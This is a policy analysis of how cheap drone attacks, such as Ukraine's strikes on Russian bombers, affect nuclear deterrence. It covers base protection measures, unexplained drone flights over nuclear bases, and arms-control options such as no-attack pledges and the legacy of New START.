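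The record supports part of Gottemoeller's argument. Ukraine attacked nuclear-capable bombers despite Russia's warnings, and kept doing so. But she describes the 2024 doctrine as threatening possible nuclear retaliation for any attack on Russia's strategic forces, while the official text covers only attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response. Ukraine may therefore have judged correctly that destroying bombers fell short of that threshold, in which case its attacks did not show that Russia was bluffing.

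Nuclear threats may not have worked any better in the past. They did not prevent the attacks on Israel in 1973 or the Falklands in 1982, so the recent cases may reflect a long-standing limit on what nuclear weapons can deter.

Successful deterrence is harder to observe than failed deterrence. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Russian bombers but is not known to have attacked a Russian ballistic-missile submarine. This may be because Ukraine fears a nuclear response, or because destroying such a submarine would not help it much in the war.

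Denial has not prevented attacks either. Russia moved its bombers and built shelters at Engels-2, but still lost two aircraft there. Gottemoeller herself writes that missiles and drones have got through Israel's layered defences, and that Iran's attacks are "sorely" testing the theory behind them. Better protection can reduce the damage but may not persuade an enemy to stop attacking, especially if each attempt costs little.

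### What the absence of nuclear use can prove

Mark Massa, a specialist in nuclear forces at the Atlantic Council, wrote within days of Spiderweb that analysts had exaggerated the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks. He argued that too many assume a nuclear state under such an attack will feel overwhelming pressure to use nuclear weapons, perhaps before assessing the damage. He called this logic convincing but "empirically unsupported". He made an exception for attacks that could destroy a large part of an arsenal, and noted that Russia might still respond.

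Eighteen months later his main prediction has held up, and it also fits Russia's earlier behaviour. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* lists Russian "red lines", such as strikes on Crimea and deliveries of Western tanks, F-16 fighters and ATACMS missiles. None of those steps led to nuclear escalation. In 2022 Putin announced a special regime for his nuclear forces, but the units' activity did not change.

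Russia's nuclear doctrine has no automatic trigger, and the damage from Spiderweb did not clearly meet any of its conditions for nuclear use. Massa therefore overstated the case when he described Spiderweb as "exactly the sort of attack that would trigger" Russia's lowered threshold. His description makes Russia's restraint look more surprising than it was.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much we can infer from the record. The record includes six attacks on Russian targets connected with nuclear forces: the radars, Spiderweb, Taganrog, the two strikes on Engels-2, and Savasleyka. If each independently carried the same risk r of nuclear use, the chance that none would lead to it is (1 − r)^6.

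| Risk of nuclear use per attack | Chance of six attacks without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 1% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Six attacks without nuclear use are strong evidence that such attacks do not usually lead to nuclear war. They do little to distinguish a 5 per cent risk per attack from a 1 per cent risk. Over 50 attacks, however, a 5 per cent risk would mean a 92 per cent chance of at least one nuclear use, while a 1 per cent risk would mean a chance of about 40 per cent. Ruling out a 1 per cent risk by the usual statistical test would take about 300 attacks without nuclear use.

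Even this overstates how much the record shows, because the six attacks were not independent. They all took place in one war, and Putin decided how to respond each time. If he settled early on conventional replies, the later attacks added little information. A different leader, or Putin in a worse position, might decide differently.

The evidence is also limited because most of the losses fell on Russia's bombers, which matter least to its second strike. Nobody has destroyed a loaded ballistic-missile submarine or a group of mobile intercontinental launchers, so there is no direct evidence of how Russia or any other nuclear state would react to such a loss. The radar attacks come closest because they affected a system that Russia needs to retaliate quickly, but its other sensors covered much of the gap. Massa's exception for attacks on a large part of an arsenal therefore covers the untested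 cases that matter most for first-strike stability.

### Could gradual losses bring nuclear use closer?

Some analysts worry less about how Russia would react to a single attack than about many small losses adding up. Each loss may be too minor to provoke a nuclear response, but together they could leave Russia more afraid for its forces and with fewer conventional weapons to use before it turned to nuclear ones.

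Kaushal and Dolzikova cite a 2019 article in which Major General Andrei Sterlin of the Russian General Staff and his co-authors wrote that long-range conventional missiles give a leader some flexibility before using nuclear weapons. Sterlin and his co-authors also argued that if one side could not be sure of surviving a nuclear first strike, both sides would be drawn towards early escalation. Losing bombers could reduce Russia's flexibility and also make it less sure of surviving a first strike, since the same aircraft carry conventional and nuclear cruise missiles.

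Kaushal and Dolzikova's study, however, is mainly about American precision weapons and missile defences, not Ukrainian drones. They also stress that Russia will not necessarily lose its ability to retaliate and has several ways to offset the danger. They found that doubts about its second strike gave Russia a reason to declare a high threshold for nuclear use, because such doubts make a limited nuclear strike riskier. Russia lowered its declared threshold in 2024, before Spiderweb, so the losses of 2025 and 2026 cannot explain that change.

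Russia may have lost the use of more bombers than those burnt out in attacks. *More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed* (Zoria, 2026) reports an open-source count in which only 24 of 55 Tu-95s remained active, 22 of them 6,000 kilometres from Ukraine. If the count is right, more of these bombers are idle than have been destroyed. Ukrainian attacks may have contributed by forcing old aircraft to move and fly more, but some of the idle bombers might have been out of use anyway.

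So far Russia has responded to these losses by moving the remaining bombers and continuing its conventional raids. Most of its warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, so it has little reason to use nuclear weapons early just to avoid losing its bombers. That could change if attacks spread to other parts of the force.

A collapse at the front may be more dangerous than the loss of bombers. Gottemoeller writes that Putin "evidently came close" to using tactical nuclear weapons early in the invasion, to stop a rout of his troops in south-eastern Ukraine. She thinks advice from his own commanders and pressure from China and India helped dissuade him.

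## Protecting bases and forces against cheap attack

After Operation Spiderweb, Russia moved its bombers, built shelters and hung nets over submarines. Each of these measures interferes with one or two of the six stages of an attack, from finding the target to confirming the result. Such measures can help even if none is perfect. If the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of success at every stage, lowering that to 60 per cent at any three stages cuts the overall chance from 26 per cent to 11 per cent.

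### Shelters and nets

A hardened shelter limits the damage a weapon can do to a parked aircraft. The usual American design has steel-lined concrete walls 46 centimetres thick, according to the Whole Building Design Guide's *Hardened Aircraft Shelters*. A shelter also hides whether an aircraft is inside, which makes it harder to find targets and confirm damage. If ten bombers are spread among 20 closed shelters, an attacker who doesn't know which are occupied has to hit all 20 to be sure of hitting every bomber.

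Heavy missiles with penetrating warheads can destroy aircraft shelters, but an open letter quoted in TWZ's *Does the U.S. need to be building hardened aircraft shelters* argues that shelters would still "force China to use more force to destroy each aircraft". TWZ adds that even lighter shelters could help against drones, which the letter did not mention. Nets are lighter still, but they are best suited to stopping small quadcopters. Neither shelters nor nets protect aircraft parked outside them, and Ukraine destroyed a Tu-95 at Engels-2 after Russia had built shelters there.

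China has invested far more in shelters than the United States. It more than doubled its shelters between 2010 and 2020, to about 800, according to a study cited in Air Force Times' *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say* (2026). The US Air Force published a base modernisation strategy that did not mention new hardened shelters, as TWZ's *Plans For New Hardened Aircraft Shelters Notably Absent* reported. In 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for "more and more bunkers", but he was speaking about bases in the Middle East.

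### Dispersal, decoys and repair

Dispersal gives the attacker more places to find and reach. Planners have weighed it against shelters since at least 1954, when Stockton's *Preservation of Tactical Air Combat Potential in Western Europe* compared the two as protection against atomic attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a 2023 RAND report rated shelters, dispersal, prepositioned munitions and fast runway repair as the most cost-effective ways to protect air bases.

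Dispersal is expensive mainly because every extra base needs its own guards, fuel and maintenance crews. Keeping bombers in the air is more expensive still. A force would need about 23 aircraft to keep one constantly airborne if each flew the 31 hours a month that Wohlstetter found in the 1950s.

The new base may also be within the attacker's reach. On 9 November 2026 the United States moved more than a dozen aircraft out of RAF Mildenhall, in eastern England, because of a reported threat from Iran. At least two went to nearby RAF Lakenheath, where personnel had to take shelter from suspected drones four days later, according to Militarnyi's *Unidentified Drones Over RAF Lakenheath Air Base* (2026).

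Decoys make it harder for an attacker to identify the real aircraft. If a defence stops nine drones in ten, an attacker needs 22 drones for a 90 per cent chance of reaching a given bomber. Four convincing decoys for each bomber would raise that number to 110. At $20,000 each, the drones would still cost only $2.2 million, so decoys are most useful against an attacker with a fixed number of weapons, as Ukraine had when it smuggled 117 quadcopters into Russia. They work less well if an agent near the base can see which aircraft the crews refuel and fly.

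Repair and reserves reduce the lasting effect of damage. Engineers can fill a crater in a runway but cannot restore a burnt-out Tu-95. Spare capacity helps most with warning and communications, as it did after the attack on the Armavir radar. However, it requires paying in peacetime for equipment that seems unnecessary.

### Guns, interceptors and jamming

Guns fire cheap ammunition, but their short range gives them little time to use it. If a gun can hit drones up to two kilometres away, a drone approaching at 150 km/h is in range for 48 seconds. If 22 arrive together, the gun has about two seconds for each. Bullets and debris also fall on people living nearby.

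Interceptors can reach farther. Poland and Romania received the American Merops interceptor system in November 2025. It had accounted for an estimated 40 per cent of the Shahed drones destroyed in Ukraine, according to *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026). But interceptors need sensors that can detect the target, and European radar networks were built to track fast aircraft at high altitude. Defenders can also run out of interceptors.

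Jamming disrupts navigation and can stop many drones at once without using ammunition, but it does not stop drones that steer themselves or trail a fibre-optic cable. Drone operators can also change frequency to avoid jamming. Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, said that small drones over the Kleine-Brogel air base in November 2025 first tested the security services' frequencies, and that the jammers then failed against larger drones.

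### Guarding the surroundings

Guards outside the fence can stop attackers from bringing short-range drones close enough to strike. In Spiderweb, this would have meant finding the trucks before they released their drones. If an attacker can launch a drone from ten kilometres away, the guards have to watch more than 300 square kilometres around the base, much of it probably private land. Searching trucks there takes police time and delays freight. These searches do nothing against drones launched from 1,000 kilometres away or from a ship.

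Investigators can sometimes find would-be attackers before they act. In October 2026 the United States withdrew its bombers from RAF Fairford, in western England, after reports of a planned attack on the base. British police charged two men over suspicious activity nearby and suspect one of working with Iranian intelligence.

### What a shelter costs and what it protects

Public prices for aircraft shelters are old. doc.surf's *Hardened aircraft shelter*, a copy of an online encyclopedia article, gives $4 million for one American single-aircraft shelter in 1999, or about $8 million after inflation. A B-52 bomber needs roughly 11 times the floor area of an F-15 fighter. If cost rises in proportion to area, a bomber shelter would cost about $90 million, though the wider roof might make it more expensive. The US Air Force has put the average price of its new B-21 bomber at $692 million in 2022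 dollars.

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One B-21 bomber | $692 million |
| One hardened shelter large enough for a B-52 | $90 million |
| 22 Shahed-type drones | $440,000 |

The shelter costs about 200 times as much as the drones, which makes it look like a terrible bargain. But what matters to the defender is how much loss the shelter prevents. It is worth its price if

reduction in the chance of losing the bomber × value of the bomber > cost of the shelter.

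Here the shelter has to reduce the chance of losing the bomber by 13 percentage points, equivalent to removing a risk of about half a per cent a year over 30 years. The shelter would also force the attacker to use heavier weapons, such as Tomahawks at $2 million each.

The same reasoning applies to interceptors. Suppose a $1 million interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a $20,000 drone that would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of destroying the bomber. Firing the interceptor prevents an expected loss of about $55 million, even though it costs 50 times as much as the drone. Firing it at a drone heading for an empty field prevents no loss.

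Edwards and colleagues still have a good reason to worry about the price of interceptors. In a long campaign, an attacker could exhaust a defender's money or interceptors by forcing the defender to spend $50 million to stop every $1 million worth of drones. This matters a great deal for Ukrainian cities, which Russia attacks week after week, but much less for a bomber base that has to survive one surprise attack. For the base, the number of interceptors ready to fire is more important than their price. These prices also don't include the bomber's value as part of a retaliatory force.

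### How exposed American bombers and missiles are

Paul Amato of the Atlantic Council says that American B-2 and B-52 bombers stand on open ramps or in unhardened hangars, and that the B-21 will apparently have similar protection. He also warns that drones launched from farmland near missile silos could attack the launch control centres and delay a launch.

The bases have some active protection. Days after Spiderweb, General Thomas Bussiere said that the Air Force already had counter-drone systems around its strategic air bases. At the time, he led Air Force Global Strike Command, which is responsible for American bombers and land-based missiles.

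Less than a year later, unidentified drones flew over one of those bases, Barksdale in Louisiana, which houses B-52s and has an important role in nuclear command. *'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted* (Margolin and Katersky, 2026) first reported a confidential briefing that described "multiple waves of 12-15 drones" over sensitive areas, including the flight line, between 9 and 15 March 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barksdale Air Force Base drone incursion*, the briefing also described long-range control links, signals unlike those of commercial drones and resistance to jamming.

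Air Force Global Strike Command's *FACT CHECK* confirms several unauthorised flights from 9 March and says operations continued, but it does not confirm the technical details. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern* calls this the first publicly reported case of drone incursions at an American bomber base. At the start of April the case was still under investigation as suspected criminal activity, according to The Washington Times (2026).

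### Unexplained flights over nuclear bases

Witnesses have reported drones over several European bases with a nuclear role. They include Kleine-Brogel in Belgium and Volkel in the Netherlands, which store American nuclear bombs; Île Longue, home to France's ballistic-missile submarines; and Lakenheath, an American fighter base in England. European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026) quotes an IISS statement that American nuclear weapons arrived at Lakenheath in July 2025, but neither the American nor the British government has confirmed this.

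| Base | Date | Report | Public finding on origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakenheath and three other US bases in England | November 2024 | Up to 20 drones at a time | Police identified no suspects |
| Kleine-Brogel | November 2025 | Drones on three consecutive nights | None |
| Volkel | 21 November 2025 | Up to ten drones | None, and no wreckage |
| Île Longue | 4 December 2025 | Five drones | France has not blamed any state |
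| Barksdale | March 2026 | Waves of 12–15 drones | None by early April |
| Lakenheath | 13 November 2026 | Suspected drone activity | None announced |

On the evening of 13 November 2026, American personnel at RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk took shelter after receiving an alert marked "REAL WORLD". A US Air Force official said that security forces had responded to "suspected unauthorized drone activity" and that it had affected no people, aircraft or infrastructure (Altman 2026, *Suspected Drones Over RAF Lakenheath Just Triggered Security Response*). Britain's Ministry of Defence said the situation was over and it was working to establish the facts (Greatest Hits Radio, *Suspected unauthorised drone activity over RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk prompts response*). The base was already on its second-highest security level because of a reported Iranian threat, but neither government has publicly linked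 Iran to the drones.

Even the earlier flights in England remain disputed. BBC's *Foreign powers or phantom menace?* reports that many witnesses in November 2024 were military personnel, and that police officers saw large "non-hobby" drones. About 60 British troops joined the search, according to Forces News. A public appeal produced around 170 reports, of which Edwards and colleagues say about half were credible. The Ministry of Defence Police closed its inquiry without identifying a suspect, as BBC's *Airbases drone inquiry ends without any suspects* reports. UK Defence Journal writes that the presence of drones at several of these incidents is "hotly disputed". But in July 2026 the US Air Force confirmed to Altman that small drones had flown over several of its British bases in 2024 (*Russia "Highly Likely" Behind Drone Incursions Over U.S. Bases In England*, 2026).

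Edwards and colleagues collected 144 reported drone sightings across Europe between August 2024 and February 2026. They judge it highly likely that Russia ran a drone campaign, and likely that ships linked to Russia launched some of the drones. They have only medium confidence that the Kremlin directed the campaign centrally. Their best evidence is from February 2026, when Swedish forces jammed a drone near the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* at Malmö. Sweden's military assessed that the drone was Russian and came from a Russian spy ship. This makes ship launches a realistic explanation for the other cases, but no European government has publicly tied a ship to a flight over a nuclear base.

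The ship-tracking evidence for those flights is much weaker. When drones appeared over Île Longue, the nearest suspect tanker was just over 100 kilometres away, and a cargo ship linked to earlier incidents was about 350 kilometres away. The Orlan-10, a Russian drone that could have made such flights, has an advertised range of 500 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers almost 800,000 square kilometres, including some of the world's busiest shipping lanes, so it would probably contain a Russian-linked ship on many nights without drone sightings. A better test would compare how often such ships were in range on nights with and without sightings.

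Journalists at Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 sightings from autumn 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. Edwards and colleagues reply that European radars were so poor at detecting small drones that real flights would often go unconfirmed. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't make the lack of confirmation evidence for their theory. Failed jamming is also ambiguous. Jammers had no effect at Lakenheath in 2024, which would suggest sophisticated drones if drones were there, but jamming would not affect a misidentified aircraft either.

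Russian reconnaissance could plausibly explain some of these flights, but this has not been established. Whoever was responsible, the defenders at several bases had neither captured a drone nor found a pilot after days of reported flights. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Russia ‘launched drones to spy on Britain’s nuclear sites’ during 15-month campaign* (2026) called peacetime disruption and surveillance "consequential but not catastrophic". Failure to catch the drones or their pilots would be much more serious if the drones carried explosives.

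### New powers and programmes

Both rules and equipment have caused problems for American bases. For *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General visited ten installations and operations where drone incursions had occurred. They found more than 20 separate policies, orders, manuals and checklists on counter-drone defence, most of them secret. A federal provision called Section 130i covers nine categories of site, including nuclear deterrence but not pilot training. Luke Air Force Base in Arizona therefore lacked this protection, even though 75 per cent of the world's F-35 pilots train there, according to Military Times' *Bureaucratic confusion leaves DOD sites exposed to drones, DOD IG says* (2026).

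Hegseth signed new guidance on 8 December 2025 that merged the policies and gave commanders authority beyond the fence line, according to the Department of War. Unauthorised surveillance of a protected site now counts as a threat, so a commander may shoot down a drone that is only filming (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department's task force, JIATF-401, supplies equipment and helps to write the rules. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, says its greatest challenge is having trained people and the right policy and process (U.S. Army, *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*).

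The Barksdale flights began three months after Hegseth signed the guidance, so clearer authority did not by itself solve the problem. Afterwards, Global Strike Command temporarily deployed more equipment and said it was working on protection for its missile fields, weapons storage areas and bombers. It withheld the details and locations, so outsiders cannot judge how well the bases are protected now.

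European governments have also widened their legal powers to stop drones. Germany now allows its police to shoot them down and has announced a joint national drone-defence centre. Britain's Armed Forces Bill would give military personnel greater powers to defeat drones that threaten bases. In 2025 Romania authorised its forces to destroy intruding drones, but when a Russian drone entered its airspace that September, two F-16 pilots held fire because debris might have hurt people on the ground.

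Little public data shows how much governments spend on nuclear bases specifically. AllMind AI's *Airbases drone inquiry ends without any suspects*, an automated summary of the BBC report, puts British spending at roughly £4 billion on drones and more than £1 billion on air and missile defence, but these sums cover all the armed forces. The European Union plans a continent-wide network of sensors, jammers and interceptors by the end of 2027. Its members disagree about the funding, and Edwards and colleagues object that the network would engage a drone only after it entered European airspace and could not act against the ship that launched it.

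### Defences that calm a crisis

CSIS argues that local defence of nuclear forces is stabilising. It recommends better protection for bombers and interceptors that stop warheads in the last part of their flight and cover only a small area. Such defences could not protect American cities from Chinese retaliation. In the threshold model, they raise the loss an enemy can expect from striking first, without reducing the loss the defending state would suffer if it struck first.

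Defending cities, unlike defending bases and forces, would make the United States much more willing to strike first. A national missile defence that could stop 30 warheads might stop all the warheads that CSIS expects China's mobile missiles to deliver after an American first strike in 2035, but only a tenth of a 300-warhead Chinese first strike. The United States would therefore lose little if it struck first and a great deal if it waited.

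Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council suggests that Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, might also be responsible for protecting bomber bases from drones. That could save money, but Chinese analysts would find it harder to tell local defence from national defence, and China already objects to Golden Dome as an attempt to gain "absolute security". This objection applies little to nets, guns and small drone interceptors, which cannot stop an intercontinental missile.

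Erath argues more broadly that advanced equipment and high spending do not guarantee security when an attacker can use cheap technology creatively, and that relying on nuclear forces for national security can be a serious mistake. His argument is a good reason to doubt that any base is safe, but it does little to justify leaving bombers in the open. Shelters can also harm a third country. A Russian shelter makes a nuclear first strike on Russia less tempting, but it also protects the bombers that fire missiles at Ukraine.

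### Responses that may make a crisis worse

CSIS thinks that China's silos would add little to its second-strike capability unless China adopted launch on warning and improved its warning system, which had three satellites in 2025. Launch on warning could lead China to fire its missiles in response to a false alarm. If the chance of that were one in a thousand each year, it would be about 3 per cent over 30 years.

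Launch on warning is also poorly suited to attacks by cheap drones. Satellites that detect the heat of missile launches would miss quadcopters leaving a truck, and the first sign of an attack might be an exploding bomber. And the policy is mainly meant to save missiles in silos, which small drones can hardly threaten.

Delegated launch authority lets commanders fire if they lose contact with their leaders. It reduces the benefit of attacking the command network, but increases the number of people who could launch by mistake. If each of 20 commanders had a one in a thousand chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 2 per cent. A government can reduce this risk by delegating authority only after several independent signs that the leadership is gone, as Britain does with the sealed letters on its submarines. Attacks on radio links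 with cheap weapons could make that judgement harder, because a commander who lost contact might wrongly conclude that the government had been destroyed.

An enemy may read sudden dispersal as preparation for an attack. Regular practice in peacetime can reduce this danger, because routine movements are less alarming. But it also adds wear on vehicles and aircraft and, if real warheads travel with them, creates more opportunities for accidents and theft. Massa recommends shelters in peacetime but would reserve airborne alerts and backup airfields for a crisis or conflict, when an enemy is most likely to misread them.

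A larger arsenal leaves more weapons after an attack, but the enemy may see the additional weapons as a threat to its own forces. Massa writes that China's build-up puts pressure on the United States to enlarge its arsenal, because American strategy includes being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. He suggests that advanced conventional weapons, perhaps including drones, could destroy some of those weapons and reduce the number of additional nuclear weapons the United States needs. But American drones aimed at China's launchers would give China another reason to build more missiles.

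## Agreements that could reduce the danger

A government can shelter its bombers on its own, but it needs other governments' cooperation to learn quickly that an attack was a mistake, or to get a promise that they won't attack. The main agreements in force predate cheap drones. Most ideas for updating them come from scholars, and governments have formally proposed very little.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Danger it addresses | Likely objectors |
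|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking nuclear installations | In force between India and Pakistan | Radioactive release and retaliation for it | None, but it omits most nuclear forces |
| Pledge not to attack military nuclear sites | Scholars' idea | Retaliation, or pressure to use weapons before losing them | Ukraine, United States, Russia |
| Pledge not to attack command and warning systems | Scholars' idea | Loss of warning | United States, Russia, China |
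| Buffer zones around nuclear bases | Scholars' idea | Surprise attack from close by | States that gather intelligence there |
| Separate nuclear and conventional bombers | US-Russian rule, expired February 2026 | Conventional strikes that also hit nuclear forces | Russia |
| Hotlines and notifications | In force between several pairs of states | Misreading an attack or blaming the wrong state | Few in principle |
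| Limits on anti-submarine activity in agreed waters | Scholars' idea, once a Soviet proposal | Fear of losing submarines | United States and its allies |
| Human approval of targets near nuclear forces | Scholars' idea | Accidental attack | States whose drones face heavy jamming |

### What India and Pakistan have promised

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack or damage each other's nuclear installations, or help anyone else to do so. The agreement covers reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every New Year's Day since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of the sites' locations.

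The exchange has survived several crises, probably because it requires so little of both sides. It involves no inspections, and neither government publishes its list. Each has to judge from its own intelligence whether the other's list is complete, and after the first exchange both had doubts.

The agreement does not name missile launchers, aircraft or command posts, so India did not clearly break it in May 2025 when it struck Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Extending the agreement to warhead stores would help Pakistan most, since it keeps its warheads apart from its launchers. But if the stores were listed, India would know where to strike if the agreement collapsed. The two governments could protect all warhead stores without saying where they are, but an attacker could then claim that it did not know what it was hitting.

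### Pledges to spare military nuclear sites

In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Rose Gottemoeller proposes that nuclear-armed states pledge not to attack any military nuclear facility, citing the Indian and Pakistani practice as a precedent. All other states could join later. She wants to extend the taboo on using nuclear weapons to conventional attacks on nuclear targets. If states kept the pledge, they would carry out fewer attacks that governments have threatened to answer with nuclear weapons, and governments would have fewer occasions to fear losing their arsenals.

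Satellites would usually reveal an attack that broke an agreement, because a burnt-out bomber is hard to hide, but they might not reveal who was responsible. Nobody could check whether a state was secretly preparing such an attack. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but neither could verify that the other had done so, and either could re-aim its missiles within minutes.

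In her earlier article, *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller proposed broader negotiations because she expected every state's hidden forces to become easy to find. Nuclear-armed states would declare one another's retaliatory forces off limits, exchange information about them, discuss how to make them safer, and set up secure crisis links between leaders. They might also agree on measures to defend the forces directly. She also suggested verifiable limits on some weapons and technologies, but conceded that the history of controlling technology is "not encouraging".

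The United States would find it hard to declare Russian or Chinese nuclear forces off limits, because its strategy includes attacking them in a war. Acton and Panda count seven nuclear-armed states that have not pursued the ability to make such attacks. Those seven would give up little by making this promise, but the United States and Russia would have to abandon part of their strategy or make a promise that few would believe.

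A narrower pledge could cover only early-warning satellites, radars and the communications that carry nuclear orders. States would give up fewer targets, and leaders would be less likely to lose their warning system during a war. But the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine all seem to see reasons to attack such systems in a conventional war.

New START, the expired US-Russian treaty, barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other sensors that the other used to check compliance. Gottemoeller suggests adapting this rule to today's much larger networks of sensors.

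A pledge could greatly reduce the number of attacks but also make the remaining ones more alarming, because an enemy with no nuclear plans would be less likely to carry them out. If a pledge cut the chance that such an enemy would attack a certain radar from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, then by Bayes' rule an attack on it in a crisis might raise leaders' estimate of the chance of nuclear use to 34 per cent instead of 5 per cent. States that made such a pledge would therefore need a quick way to explain an accident.

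### Buffer zones

Gottemoeller reports that some analysts would extend protection to the area around warhead stores. In peacetime, states could also agree to keep their drones, drone-carrying ships and surveillance vessels a minimum distance from each other's nuclear bases. A 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan similarly bars each country's combat aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the other's airspace.

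The defender could use radar and ship-tracking data to check compliance, but the unexplained flights over European bases show that such evidence is often inadequate. A zone at sea would also include fishing boats and cargo ships, any of which might carry quadcopters. The major navies watch each other's submarine bases from international waters and would not want to stop.

A buffer zone would not have prevented Operation Spiderweb. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and its agents were breaking Russian law when they brought the drones near the airfields. Buffer zones could do more to prevent misunderstandings between states at peace.

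### Should a pledge protect bombers that are firing missiles?

Ukraine has an obvious reason to reject Gottemoeller's pledge. Russia's bombers fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so a promise to spare their bases would protect aircraft that are killing Ukrainians. Ukraine would have to shoot down the missiles instead of destroying the bombers on the ground. The pledge would also reward Russia for using the same aircraft for nuclear and conventional missions, and other states might keep conventional weapons at nuclear bases to shield those weapons from attack.

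One reply is to withdraw protection from aircraft, including bombers, once they take part in a conventional war. International law already contains a similar conditional protection. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a nuclear power station can lose its special protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

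This would be hard to apply to Russia, which, as Fabian Hoffmann notes in Missile Matters, has no separate nuclear and conventional bomber fleets. Ukraine could therefore argue that the exemption covered every Russian bomber, which would leave the pledge with almost no bombers to protect. Russia could argue that the exemption covered only bombers flying a raid that day, which would leave Ukraine unable to strike any bomber on the ground.

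Physically separating the fleets would solve more of the problem. New START barred the two sides from basing nuclear-equipped and conventional heavy bombers together unless they agreed otherwise, and required the nuclear and conventional versions of a bomber type to be distinguishable, according to the treaty text in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The United States added identifying fins to its nuclear-capable B-52Hs, and in the treaty's first year it held an exhibition to show Russian officials that the B-1B could no longer carry nuclear weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Gottemoeller, then a US official, told an audience in Washington that inspectors could also use radiation detectors to check that objects on a bomber were not nuclear.

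In theory, Russia could divide its bombers into separate nuclear and conventional fleets. It has about 50 working Tu-95s and Tu-160s. If it reserved 20 Tu-95s for nuclear missions, they could carry between 120 and 280 cruise missiles, compared with the 200 weapons it keeps at bomber bases. The other 30 bombers would be more than enough for a typical raid on Ukraine, which uses seven to 11. But Russia has only a few airfields that can permanently house these aircraft, and giving each fleet its own bases would make both less flexible. Russia would also have to trust Ukraine to spare the nuclear fleet. The United States and Russia never fully settled their disputes over converted aircraft, and Russia was still complaining about American conversions in 2026.

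Alternatively, the pledge could leave out bombers and cover only silos, long-range mobile launchers and ballistic-missile submarines. Ukraine would give up little, because none of these is being used in the war. Even so, it might want something in return for easing Russian fears, such as a Russian promise not to attack Ukrainian nuclear power stations or the substations that supply them with electricity.

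This narrower pledge is the most realistic version for the current war. It would not protect the bombers that Ukraine has been destroying, but their loss only slightly weakens Russia's second strike.

### Did New START force Russia to leave its bombers in the open?

After Spiderweb, many commentators blamed New START for leaving Russia's bombers exposed. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) reported that the treaty obliged Russia to keep them visible to satellites. Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, wrote that the bombers "HAVE to be out in full view", according to Asianet Newsable.

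The claim is false. The treaty required a state to display a bomber in the open only when it wanted to show that it had eliminated the aircraft. Article X exempted "the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms" from its ban on concealment that would prevent the other side from checking compliance by satellite. Those arms include heavy bombers, and Pavel Podvig told Meduza that the shelters include hangars.

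EurAsian Times' *"Sitting Ducks" For Ukraine!* says the treaty did not explicitly require bombers to be parked outside, but describes the practice as a customary result of satellite verification. Visible aircraft were easier to count, which may have encouraged the habit. However, Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, and could have built hangars long before that without breaking the treaty.

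### What remains after New START

At its best, New START gave each government a detailed picture of the other's forces. The two sides exchanged full databases twice a year, and each could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In the first year they sent about 1,800 notifications, or about five a day. One type of notification reported that a heavy bomber had left its home country for more than 24 hours.

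Most of this had ended before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia stopped sending data and notifications in 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the numerical limits for another year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. The United States did not accept. In February 2026 a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no informal agreement to observe the limits, according to RFE/RL.

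Two older agreements do not depend on New START. One, from 1988, requires notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and the other, from 1989, requires notice of major strategic exercises. The United States said in June 2023 that it was still observing both. Deep Cuts, a group of American, German and Russian specialists, judged that the United States and Russia could count each other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well with satellites and other national sensors, but would become less confident about the number of deployed warheads without inspections. Acton and Panda wrote in July 2026 that neither country was known to have exceeded the old limits.

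New START required each side to report changes in its forces. If the treaty had been fully functioning when Russia lost bombers, Washington would have received a Russian count of the surviving aircraft. Instead, public estimates of the number of Tu-95s in 2026 range from 42 to 55.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes replacing some of the lost verification measures with "Cooperative Technical Means". States would agree to monitor one another with national or commercial satellites, which could track bombers and count missile launchers. The idea suits governments that will not admit foreign inspectors. But satellites that track bombers well enough to verify an agreement may also help an attacker find the bombers, so states might prefer to delay the images or limit how often they take them.

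### Successor talks and drones

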